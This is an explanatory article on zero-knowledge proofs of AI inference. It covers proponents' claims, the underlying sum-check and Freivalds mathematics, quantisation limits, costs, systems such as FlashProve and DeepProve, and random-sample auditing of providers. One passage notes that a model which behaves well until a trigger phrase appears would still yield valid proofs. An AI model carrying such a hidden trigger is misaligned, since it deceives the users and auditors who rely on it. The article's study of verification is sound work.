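# Zero-knowledge proofs of AI inference (zkML) as a means of trust and accountability

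## The argument that cryptographic proofs can hold AI providers to account

Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) is a set of cryptographic methods that let the operator of an AI model prove that a given output came from a given model without revealing the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) begins its review with papers from 2017. Since 2023, cryptographers, start-up founders and investors have promoted these proofs as a way to hold AI companies to account. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, entered the field with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which presents FlashProve, a prototype that generates proofs for the replies of a 400-billion-parameter model.

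A customer who sends a prompt to an AI service cannot tell which model wrote the reply. A routing service, which passes prompts on to various models, might secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might tamper with the text as it is sent back. Anthropic adds that even a high-quality reply is unreliable evidence of where it came from.

In early 2023, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described on the podcast Zero Knowledge how an AI service could go wrong. He thought the most realistic case was a hacker making a medical prediction service return false results. A provider might also serve the wrong version of a model by mistake, or run a smaller one to save money. His co-author Yi Sun pointed out that the problem is worst when a model makes predictions beyond human ability, because people cannot check those by looking, as they can check whether a photo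 shows a cat. Customers cannot simply rerun the computation either. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is infeasible for large models, and most commercial providers keep their models secret.

### How a provider would prove its answer

In the a16z crypto podcast episode *AI x crypto*, Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh gives the example of a customer who has paid for GPT-4 and wants to be sure that the provider is not quietly running GPT-3. Boneh advises a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

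A model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the input. Before offering the model to users, the provider puts the weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes that string as a commitment. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the string, and the provider cannot feasibly find other weights that produce the same string, so it cannot swap models unnoticed.

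When the customer sends a prompt, the provider runs the model and returns the answer with a small file, the proof. The provider is called the prover and the customer the verifier. The customer's software checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the published commitment. It never sees the weights, which are the private witness, meaning the secret information that makes the prover's statement true.

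Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model with those weights, $H$ for the hash function and $c$ for the commitment. The provider proves that it knows some $\theta$ for which

$$H(\theta) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f_\theta(x) = y.$$

The equation on the right means that the model produces this answer from this prompt. This alone gives the customer little assurance, because a provider could satisfy the equation with any weights, including those of a cheaper model with the same design. The equation on the left ties the provider to the weights it announced. Kang said on Zero Knowledge that earlier zkML work left this part out, and that he and his colleagues added it by publishing a hash of the weights.

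Most proof systems need an ordinary computer program to be rewritten as an arithmetic circuit, which expresses the same computation as additions and multiplications over a finite set of whole numbers, where results that run past the end wrap around like the hours on a clock. Much of a neural network translates easily, since multiplying matrices only involves adding and multiplying. But models normally hold their weights as high-precision decimals, which take a lot of computation to imitate in a circuit, so developers round them to coarser numbers, often small integers, in a step called quantisation. On a scale where 127 stands for 1, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 93, and 93 converts back to about 0.7323.

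Each rounding error is tiny, but a model has billions of weights, so the errors can add up. EZKL, an open-source tool for making these proofs, comes with a warning that its outputs may differ slightly from those of the original model for this reason. If a provider answers with the full-precision model but proves the quantised one, the proof covers a model that did not write the customer's answer, so the provider has to serve the same version that it proves.

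Peng and colleagues break the rest into three procedures. A setup step uses the circuit to produce two public keys, one for proving and one for verifying. The prover uses the proving key, the public values and the secret weights to make a proof. The verifier checks the proof using the verifying key and the public values, then accepts or rejects it.

zkML developers usually want a kind of proof called a zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Zero-knowledge" means that the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, often a few kilobytes, and that checking it takes much less computation than running the model. "Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message, which helps with accountability because a customer can keep it and give it to someone else to check later.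 An "argument of knowledge" shows that the prover has suitable weights, not merely that such weights exist.

### What the proponents claim

The best-known early statement of the case is a16z crypto's *Checks and balances*, an essay that Elena Burger, a deal partner at the firm, published in April 2023. Campaigners were then calling for a pause in the development of systems like ChatGPT. Burger thought a halt was probably the wrong answer. She preferred open-source models and, where companies wanted to keep their weights private, zero-knowledge proofs that anyone could audit on a blockchain, though she conceded that this was not yet feasible. She listed five uses:

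1. Model authenticity. The customer checks that the provider ran the model it named, and not a cheaper one.
2. Model integrity. People who apply for a loan, say, check that the lender applied the same model to all of them.
3. Attestations. A program accepts data, such as a photograph, only with a valid digital signature from a camera or some other known source.
4. Decentralised inference or training. Many independent computers share the work of running or training a model, and each proves that it did its part.
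5. Proof of personhood. Someone shows that they are a unique human being without revealing who they are.

Only model authenticity and model integrity are about holding an AI provider to account. Attestations can support both, because even a faithfully run model gives a worthless answer if someone has tampered with its input. Decentralised computing uses the same mathematics to check hired machines. Burger called proof of personhood "quite different" from the other examples, since the person is the one who has to prove something.

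She also cautioned that proving the committed model ran guarantees nothing about what that model is like, so she wanted a third party to audit it. She warned that a quantised model might be only a crude approximation of the original. Boneh raised a similar reservation about the loan case on the a16z crypto podcast. He said a bank can prove that it judged everyone by the same model, but whether that model is fair is an open problem.

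Daniel Shorr went much further. In August 2022, as a 23-year-old at Stanford, he saw an image generated by Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards wrote himself a note: "Cryptography is the only mechanism for keeping these powerful algorithms accountable." He then founded the start-up Modulus Labs with his former roommate Ryan Cao and a school friend, Nick Cosby, to put the idea into practice (Weiss 2023, *These researchers are terrified of A.I.*, Fortune).

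The weak claim that a proof can show which committed model produced an answer should be treated separately from Shorr's strong claim that only cryptography can make AI accountable. Vendors move easily from one to the other. Lagrange, which makes a zkML system called DeepProve, complains that trust in AI rests on "policy over proof" and "has no guarantees", and then offers proofs that a certain output came from a certain model, which would replace rather little of what policy does.

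Kang told Weiss that when a patient's treatment goes wrong, the patient can request the hospital's records and check the doctors' decisions, and that people will want the same from a medical AI model. But hospitals are accountable because they have to keep records, somebody reads them, and bad ones have consequences, none of which required cryptography. A proof would make the record of which model gave the diagnosis very hard to forge, but it would not show whether the diagnosis was any good. Kang seems to have held a similar view, since he also told Weiss that the proofs are no panacea and that accountability needs several approaches at once.

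Modulus Labs' *Modulus Early Access Program (MEAP)*, an undated invitation to developers, later made the strong claim more narrowly, calling the company's proving software "the only way to enable a future of accountable AI without trusted parties". The qualification "without trusted parties" makes the claim far easier to defend. If the customer cannot rely on an auditor, court or chip maker, and the weights must stay secret, little is left except a mathematical proof. But the resulting accountability is also much weaker, because Burger's auditor is a trusted party, and without one nobody has examined the model that the proofs refer to.

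### Why the idea grew up around blockchains

The wish to do without trusted parties comes from blockchains. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement by each running the same small programs, called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out. Repeating every step on so many machines is slow and expensive, so a smart contract cannot run a large AI model and has to take the model's output from outside. The contract cannot recompute that output, and nothing guarantees that the supplier is honest. A proposed Ethereum standard for zkML lists the workarounds in use, which are trusting a central server, shrinking the model until it fits, or leaving the decision to a committee. A short proof avoids all three because checking it takes little enough computation for a smart contract to do.

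The early applications fit this setting. Modulus worked with AI Arena, a video game in which players train AI fighters and the winner of a bout earns cryptocurrency. Players therefore need to know that the fighter they face is the one their opponent trained. In *Investing in Modulus*, Walden and Levin suggest a lending service in which an AI model sets how much collateral borrowers must put up.

The blockchain industry also funded the development of these tools. Researchers first described zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, but Boneh recalled on the a16z crypto podcast that people still considered them very theoretical a decade before the episode. The engineering improved quickly once blockchain developers needed the proofs to hide transactions and compress computation.

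This history explains much of the strong claim. A smart contract cannot sue, complain to a regulator, ask to see the records, or notice that the answers have got worse, so "the only mechanism" is close to the truth for it. The phrase is a large overstatement for a patient or a loan applicant, who can do all of those things with varying success. Shorr told CoinDesk in November 2023 that his own audience was "basically smart contract devs or on-chain services who want to add AI".

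Nearly everyone who makes the argument has a financial or professional stake in it. The host of a16z crypto's podcast discloses that the firm invests in companies mentioned in the episode. Burger's main example of proof of personhood is Worldcoin, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. Walden and Levin wrote their memo to announce that their fund, Variant, was leading an investment in Modulus. Kang has since become [founding technical adviser](#) to a company called VAIL, according to a later episode of Zero Knowledge. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that investors were still funding such work in August 2026, when they put $20 million into Attestable, an Israeli start-up that wants to verify AI systems with zero-knowledge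 cryptography. These interests are a reason for more caution about the strong claim, since it is also a sales pitch, but they don't count against the weak claim, which is mathematics that anyone can check.

### What became of Modulus Labs and EZKL

Modulus first measured how well existing proof systems performed on neural networks, in *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), and then built its own prover, Remainder. The company had raised $1.3 million by May 2023 and announced another $6 million that November. In December 2024 it joined Tools for Humanity, which develops World (formerly Worldcoin), a project that scans people's irises to certify that they are human. Kennedy (2024), in *Tools for Humanity Acquires Modulus Labs*, reports that seven staff moved, including Shorr and Cao.

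The team's aim changed when it joined Tools for Humanity. Biometric Update's *Firm using cryptography to keep AI accountable joins World via TFH acquisition* quotes Shorr as writing that the team was joining "to build the largest network of real humans on the planet". Remainder became part of a system that lets users keep their iris data on their own phones, and its code appears in Least Authority's security audit of that system, *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025). The user's phone produces the proof and the identity network checks it, which is roughly the reverse of what Shorr had set out to build. Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June 2026 in what it called a strategic reset. Its more recent zero-knowledge work also concerns identity. The Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones* describes software for proving single facts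 from an identity document without showing the rest.

EZKL has stayed closer to its original purpose. Jason Morton, a mathematician on leave from Penn State, started it so that developers wouldn't have to design circuits by hand. A developer exports a model from ordinary machine-learning software in the common ONNX format, and EZKL converts the file into a circuit, generates the proofs and supplies a key that anyone can use to check them. Morton described the purpose to Weiss in terms of the weak claim, saying that people should be able to confirm that the model they think is running really is. He imagined this being used for models that sift job applications, issue parking tickets or decide who goes to prison.

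The project was still going in August 2026, with Morton as one of two listed maintainers and a company, Zkonduit, behind it. The security firm Trail of Bits had spent eleven weeks reviewing the code, according to its own record, *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025). EZKL's proposed uses are now more modest than prison sentencing, and none involves a member of the public checking up on an AI company. A medical researcher proves a model's test results to a reviewer without handing over patient data, a hedge fund proves to an investor that its secret trading model performs as reported, and a portfolio manager proves to a blockchain that a trade followed the agreed model.

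## What a proof of inference establishes in theory, and what it leaves open

A hedge fund that proves its trading record with EZKL and a company that proves its chatbot's replies rely on the same kind of mathematical statement. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set it out for language models. Besides the prompt $x$, the output $y$ and the commitment $c$, the provider makes public the architecture $f$, which is the layout of the model without its weights. The statement is that

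$$\text{there are weights } \theta \text{ that open } c \text{ and for which } f_\theta(x) = y.$$

Weights "open" a commitment if they are a valid set of weights for it, which for a hash means that hashing them gives $c$.

A proof that only showed that some weights exist which match the model's hash and produce the answer would be too weak. A 256-bit hash can take $2^{256}$ values, while a billion 8-bit weights have $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. A vast number of settings therefore share each hash, and some of them would very probably turn the prompt into any answer the provider liked. But nobody can feasibly find those settings, and a zkSNARK is an argument of knowledge, which means it shows that the provider actually knows weights that fit.

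A proof system is sound if a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability, whatever a cheating prover tries. A zkSNARK is sound only against provers with realistic computing power, since one with unlimited power could search for a second set of weights with the same hash. The probability is never zero, because the verifier tests the computation at random points instead of repeating it, but designers can make it smaller than one in $2^{100}$.

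Soundness is a theorem about a protocol, and software can depart from the protocol. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties in the proof checker Lean. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team does not promise that the running code matches the protocol.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

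Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found that checking such a product takes far less work than computing it. Suppose a prover claims that $AB = C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$, computes $A(Br)$, and compares the result with $Cr$. If the claim is true, the two always match.

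Take these matrices, and do all the arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $Br$ is $(65, 87)$. Multiplying by $A$ gives $(239, 543)$, which leaves remainders of $(37, 38)$. The product $Cr$ is also $(37, 38)$, so the claim passes.

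If the prover changes the 50 to 51, $Cr$ becomes $(37, 48)$, and the verifier catches the error. The change adds $r$'s second entry, $t$, to the result, so it goes undetected only if $t = 0$, which has a 1 in 101 chance. No other forgery has a better chance. If a row of $C$ is wrong by $d_1$ in the first column and $d_2$ in the second, the error goes undetected only when $d_1 + d_2 t = 0$, and at most one value of $t$ satisfies that. Real systems draw their random values from a set much larger than 101 numbers, which makes the chance of missing an error negligible.

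The test saves no multiplications on matrices this small. But for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' test takes about 50 million.

The prover must fix $C$ before it learns $r$. If it knew that $r$ would be $(1, 10)$, it could change the 43 to 33 and the 50 to 51, and the errors would cancel. In a live exchange, the verifier sends $r$ after $C$ is fixed. A zkSNARK has no exchange, so the prover computes $r$ by hashing everything it has written so far, including $C$, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Any change to $C$ then changes $r$ unpredictably. However, a cheating prover can try many forgeries in private, which is another reason why the chance of any one passing has to be so small.

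### From one multiplication to a whole model

Freivalds' test alone isn't enough for AI inference, because the customer would need $A$, $B$ and $C$, including the secret weights, and the intermediate results from every layer of the model. The sum-check protocol removes most of this burden. *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) traces it to a 1992 paper by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a long sum, while the verifier evaluates the formula behind the sum at one random point instead of at every term. It applies to matrix products because each entry of the product is a sum.

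The same matrices show how it works. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and replace each grid with a formula that reproduces its entries:

$$\hat A(i,j)=1+2i+j,\quad \hat B(j,k)=5+2j+k,\quad \hat C(i,k)=19+24i+3k+4ik$$

For example, $\hat A(1,0)$ is 3, the entry in the lower left of $A$. The formulas also give values for numbers other than 0 and 1, and the claim that $AB = C$ now means that, for every $i$ and $k$,

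$$\hat C(i,k)=\hat A(i,0)\,\hat B(0,k)+\hat A(i,1)\,\hat B(1,k).$$

The check then takes three steps, still modulo 101:

1. The verifier picks random values, say $i=3$ and $k=10$. The claimed $C$ gives $\hat C(3,10)=39$.
2. The prover sends the formula for the terms of the sum, $g(j)=\hat A(3,j)\,\hat B(j,10)$, which simplifies to $4+29j+2j^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=4+35=39$.
3. The verifier picks a random $j$, say 5, and finds that $g(5)=98$. It now needs only two numbers to finish, $\hat A(3,5)=12$ and $\hat B(5,10)=25$. Their product is 300, which leaves a remainder of 98, so the claim passes.

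A prover with a false $C$ would almost certainly have the wrong value in step 1, and would need a false $g$ to pass step 2. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false $g$ would pass step 3 for at most 2 of the 101 values of $j$. For matrices 4,096 wide, the sum has 4,096 terms, but the verifier needs only 12 such rounds and still ends with one number from each matrix.

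The verifier still needs those last two numbers. If one of the matrices holds weights, its number comes from the commitment. Some commitments let a provider reveal the value of a formula at one point and prove that it agrees with the committed weights. If the other matrix is the output of an earlier layer, its number becomes a new claim, which the prover and verifier check against that layer by running sum-check again. They work backwards through the model until they reach the prompt, which the customer already has. This is the idea behind the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Peng and colleagues explain that many zkML systems use GKR or sum-check because neural networks already come in layers. These protocols can also save the prover time. According to *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR*, the prover's work can grow in proportion to the size of the computation, whereas it grows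 somewhat faster in other common systems.

Sum-check does not hide the weights by itself. The formula $g$ in step 2 depends on the entries of both matrices, so a customer who collected enough of these formulas could solve for the weights. The proof is also not short compared with the prover's private data. ZKProof (2020) notes that researchers solved both problems by combining sum-check with cryptographic commitments to build zkSNARKs.

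Some steps in a language model use operations other than addition and multiplication. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising the number $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Representing these exponentials and divisions in an arithmetic circuit can take hundreds or thousands of constraints. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these constraints with lookup tables. Quantised scores are whole numbers in a limited range, so the prover and verifier can agree on a public table that lists every possible score beside its exponential. The prover then shows that each pair it used is in the table.

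For division, the prover supplies the answer and the circuit checks it by multiplying. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, rounding down, the prover shows that $17 - 5 \times 3$ lies between 0 and 4. Without that range check, the prover could claim any quotient and pick a remainder to fit. Square roots work similarly. The range check is a lookup in a table of allowed numbers. Qu and colleagues found that such a table might need more than four billion entries, so they use a method called Lasso, which splits a large table into small ones. For example, a 32-bit number can be cut into four pieces, each needing a table of only 256 entries.

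### When the proved model and the served model disagree

A proof of inference applies to the circuit's version of the model, which may give a different answer from the version that served the customer. One reason is quantisation, which requires the circuit to round both the weights and the results of multiplication. If 127 stands for 1, for example, a weight of 0.7312 is stored as 93. Squaring 93 gives 8,649, which the circuit scales back down to 68, or about 0.5354. The true square of 0.7312 is about 0.5347.

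The other reason is that AI companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, $1{,}000 + 4 + 4$ comes to 1,000 if a chip adds the 4s one at a time, because it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time. It comes to 1,010 if the chip adds the 4s together first, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips may use different orders on different runs. A circuit adds in one order and, as Gong and colleagues describe, follows public rounding rules.

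These differences are usually harmless, but a chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds each token back into the model. If two possible tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and then everything after it. An honest provider that served the reply computed in floating point would then be unable to prove it.

Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, reduce the problem by proving calculations in double-precision floating point, which has about 16 significant digits. They tested their system on standard datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that requires far smaller models than a chatbot does. Even with exact floating-point rules, the provider would have to add its numbers in the order the proof specifies.

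A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the service usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce many replies. A proof that covered only the probabilities would barely constrain a dishonest provider, who could choose any token with a probability above zero and claim it was drawn at random.

The usual solution is to generate the random choices from a seed, a starting number that determines all of them. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the seed produces the number 0.73. Numbers below 0.6 mean "yes", so the token must be "no", which the circuit can check. Gong and colleagues assume a public seed that the provider has committed to. The provider has to commit before it reads the prompt, because otherwise it could try thousands of seeds and keep the reply that suited it. A fixed seed also lets a provider answer at once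 and, if an auditor later selects the reply, rerun the model to get the same words and prove them.

### What a valid proof does not show

Even with the arithmetic and the seed settled, the proof shows only that the answer came from the model the provider committed to. If a provider commits to a cheaper model and advertises it as its best one, every proof will still pass. Customers can detect this when the weights are public, because anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. When the weights are secret, customers can verify that two answers came from the same model, but not which model it was. The model's declared size does not resolve this, because Gong and colleagues found that a valid proof does not guarantee that the provider performed as much computation as that size suggests.

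A proof also does not show that the answer is good. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer. A proof does not show that the model is fair either, a point Boneh made about bank loans. If a model behaves well until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, the provider can produce valid proofs of its outputs both with and without the phrase.

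A proof of inference does not by itself show that the model received the right input. A chatbot user knows what they typed, but a patient cannot easily tell whether the hospital gave the model the right scan. The statement being proved can require the scan to carry a valid digital signature from the scanner, similar to the attestations Burger proposed. The patient then has to trust whoever controls the signing key.

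Chatbots have a version of this problem too, because companies usually put instructions of their own, known as a system prompt, in front of the customer's text. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists changing prompts for commercial reasons among the common practices that can alter a model's output without the customer knowing. Write $s$ for the hidden instructions. What the model actually computes is

$$f_\theta(s \,\|\, x) = y,$$

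where $\|$ means that one text follows the other. If the statement covers $x$ alone, a reply written under hidden instructions will generally fail the check, and so a company that uses a system prompt needs a statement with room for $s$. But if $s$ can be any private text, the proof loses most of its value, since the company could write "recommend our partner's product" or even dictate the whole reply. The company could publish its system prompt or, if it wants to keep the text secret, commit to it as it does to the weights. Customers would then know that the instructions had not changed, though not what they were. Any filter that edits the reply after the model has run needs the same treatment.

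Proponents answer with the third-party audit that Burger called for in the a16z crypto essay. This answer is good but incomplete, and it makes the proofs much more useful. An auditor examines the weights once, computes the commitment from them and publishes it with its findings. Every later proof against that commitment shows that the audited model produced the output. The auditor must compute the commitment itself, because the provider could otherwise show it one model and commit to another.

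A provider that won't hand over its weights could instead prove the results of an evaluation run on the same committed weights, as South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Burger also hoped that proofs of training would one day give some guarantees about the model itself. These proofs would show that the weights came from the declared data and training procedure, but somebody would still have to judge whether that procedure produces a safe or fair model.

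An audit is only as good as the auditor's methods, which cryptography does not improve. To assess the service that customers use, the auditor has to examine the system prompt as well as the weights, because the same model can behave quite differently under different instructions.

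## What proving costs, and what cheaper checks cost

A zkML system's proving overhead is the computing time it takes to prove an inference, divided by the time it takes to run it. If a model answers in one second and the proof takes a minute, the overhead is 60. If the provider then tunes its ordinary servers to run the model twice as fast, the overhead doubles to 120, even though the proof still takes a minute.

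### Early measurements

In January 2023 Cao and colleagues at Modulus Labs timed six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a small network took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN, one of the six systems. Proving therefore took about 75 times as long as running the network, and the paper's cost equations give the same ratio. Cao and colleagues described the overhead as "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup", which is much higher than their own timings show.

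Chatbots use far larger models. zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. A graphics chip (GPU) does such a run in well under a second, so proving it probably took more than 1,000 times as long. How much of the model zkLLM covered is disputed. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), it dealt only with particular components, such as softmax. Proving on ordinary processors was slower still. noze cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single core, at which rate a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours.

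### Language-model provers in 2026

A chatbot runs its model once for every token it writes, and proving each run separately would be very wasteful. Gailly and colleagues, most of whom work at Lagrange, prove the finished text instead. A model can compute its predictions for every position in a complete reply in a single pass, so the proof only has to show that each token matches the prediction made from the text before it.

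With this method, DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Its developers say this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to up to 1,855 tokens a minute.

The Israeli start-up Attestable reported much higher speeds for a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. Its proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB in size. The company describes these as alpha results and expects to improve them. According to noze, it had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis by 12 August. That is a serious gap for a product sold on the promise that customers don't have to trust anyone.

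The table converts the main results to tokens per second. It includes FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, and VerInf, an open-source system that had already proved the same model. The VerInf figures come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026).

| System | Test | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
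| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one 16K-token text, one H100 | 53 | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, four 4K-token texts, one H100 | 77 | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,000 tokens, one DGX Spark | 0.02 | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, one H100 | 110 | 17 seconds |

These results are not directly comparable. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer far less powerful than an H100, so only part of the roughly 5,000-fold gap between it and FlashProve comes from better cryptography. Gemma 3 comes in sizes from under a billion parameters to 27 billion, so a speed reported for "Gemma 3" is hard to interpret without the size.

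Parameter counts can also mislead. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. If Gemma 4 31B uses all of its parameters for each token, as most models of that size do, then Attestable's 77 tokens a second involve slightly more arithmetic than FlashProve's 110. Attestable also handles longer texts, which take more work per token, and proves its non-linear steps in floating point. However, it claims 100 bits of security where FlashProve aims for 128, and proofs with a lower security target take less computation.

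### FlashProve in detail

Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, is a mixture of experts. In some of its layers, a small component called the router sends each token to one of 128 sub-networks, called experts. Another expert processes every token. FlashProve avoids most of the proving work by proving only the experts that ran. It also has to prove that the router chose them, since a provider could otherwise send tokens to whichever expert gave the answer the provider wanted. The proof hides both the weights and which experts ran.

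Anthropic's team started from a public version of the weights with 4 bits per number and converted the model to use only integer arithmetic. The weights take up about 232 GB, more than the H100's 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps them in the host computer and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. Proving one request takes about 58 seconds. Proving 24 together takes about 223 seconds, less than four times as long, partly because the batch shares some of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 64 is only slightly faster, at 123 tokens per second, and is unreliable on an 80 GB card.

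Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads about 6 MB once and then an 18.78 MB proof for each request. Each proof is thousands of times larger than the text, since 1,024 tokens of English come to about 4 KB. The proof is large partly because it is built from hash functions, which Anthropic says protects it against future quantum computers. Checking takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a customer with an ordinary laptop waits only slightly longer.

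The speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply and showed that the committed model gave it the highest score. The team also tried checking every token of the reply, and 孙 reports that this made no measurable difference to the proving time. The speed in that test was about 39 tokens a second if only reply tokens are counted.

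To measure the overhead, the team ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Proving the batch of 24 took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed for the same requests, and about 94 times as much as vLLM needed at the heaviest load tested. Modulus got a similar ratio in 2023, but it tested a toy network and didn't compare against a highly tuned GPU server.

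The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a server reads its input text in one parallel pass. Writing a reply token by token takes much more GPU time per token. Suppose prefill takes one unit of time and writing the reply takes four. The whole request then takes five units and the proof still takes 72, so the overhead falls from 72 times to about 14 times. The published figures are therefore close to a worst case for a service that writes long replies, and about right for one that reads a long document and answers yes or no.

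The cost of proving is modest in absolute terms. Proving a batch of 24 requests in 223 seconds takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is about 0.8 cents per request, plus the cost of 24 processor cores and some 290 GB of ordinary memory. This is too expensive for every line of casual chat, but trivial compared with the cost of a disputed medical diagnosis.

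The more serious obstacle is how little FlashProve can currently prove. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, for the prompt and reply combined, while Gemma 4 31B can take in 256K tokens. It also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token (Radar Digital, *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*, 2026), and not the random sampling that most chatbots use. The proofs cover an integer model rather than the floating-point one that a provider would normally serve.

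FlashProve generates its proofs after the customer has received the reply. The customer does not have to wait for the proof, but a hacker's malicious answer would arrive before anyone could detect it, and if a tampered reply leaks information, a later proof cannot undo the leak.

Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote its Lean proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec describes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs guarantee that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Somebody still has to check that the Lean statements match the protocol in the paper.

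The prover has no such guarantee. A bug in the prover could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it might leak information about the weights, which would worry the provider more than the customer. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

### Proving a random sample

A provider can make cheating risky by proving only a random sample of its replies. If proving a request takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of its prefill, proving 1% of requests adds 72% to 94% to the provider's prefill time. That nearly doubles the bill for short answers but adds much less for long ones, where prefill is a smaller share of the work.

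Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a share $q$ of its replies, and someone checks $n$ replies at random. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 5% of replies are substitutes, 60 random checks have a $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. If 1% of replies are checked, the provider will have answered about 6,000 requests by the 60th check. If it cheats on only one reply in a thousand, the same chance of catching it takes about 3,000 checks.

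The number of proofs needed does not depend on the size of the service. A provider with a million requests a day could prove 60 of them instead of 10,000 and still face a 95% chance of being caught if it cheated on 5% of requests. At an overhead of 94, those 60 proofs would add less than 0.6% to its prefill costs. So the cost of using zkML to detect large-scale substitution, which is what Boneh's GPT-4 customer worries about, would already be close to negligible if the provers could handle ordinary requests.

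This calculation assumes that the replies are fixed before the draw and that the provider can't predict the draw. Otherwise, the provider could replace bad replies once it knew which it had to prove, or use the right model only for the requests it knew would be drawn. Customers can ensure the replies are fixed by keeping their copies, and the provider can publish a hash of each day's prompts and replies. To make the draw unpredictable, the customer or an auditor could choose the requests, or the parties could use a public source of random numbers that appears after the replies are fixed. A provider that fails to prove a chosen reply must count as having failed the check, whatever reason it gives.

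Sampling gives an individual much weaker protection. If the provider cheats one customer on all 200 of their requests, those make up 0.02% of a million, and 60 checks across the whole service have about a 1% chance of including one of them. The customer could expose the fraud for certain by choosing one of their own replies to check. But no sampling scheme protects much against the case Kang thought most realistic, a hacker who alters a medical result. If the hacker changes one reply and the provider proves 1% of replies, there is a 99% chance that the altered one goes unchecked.

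### Cheaper checks

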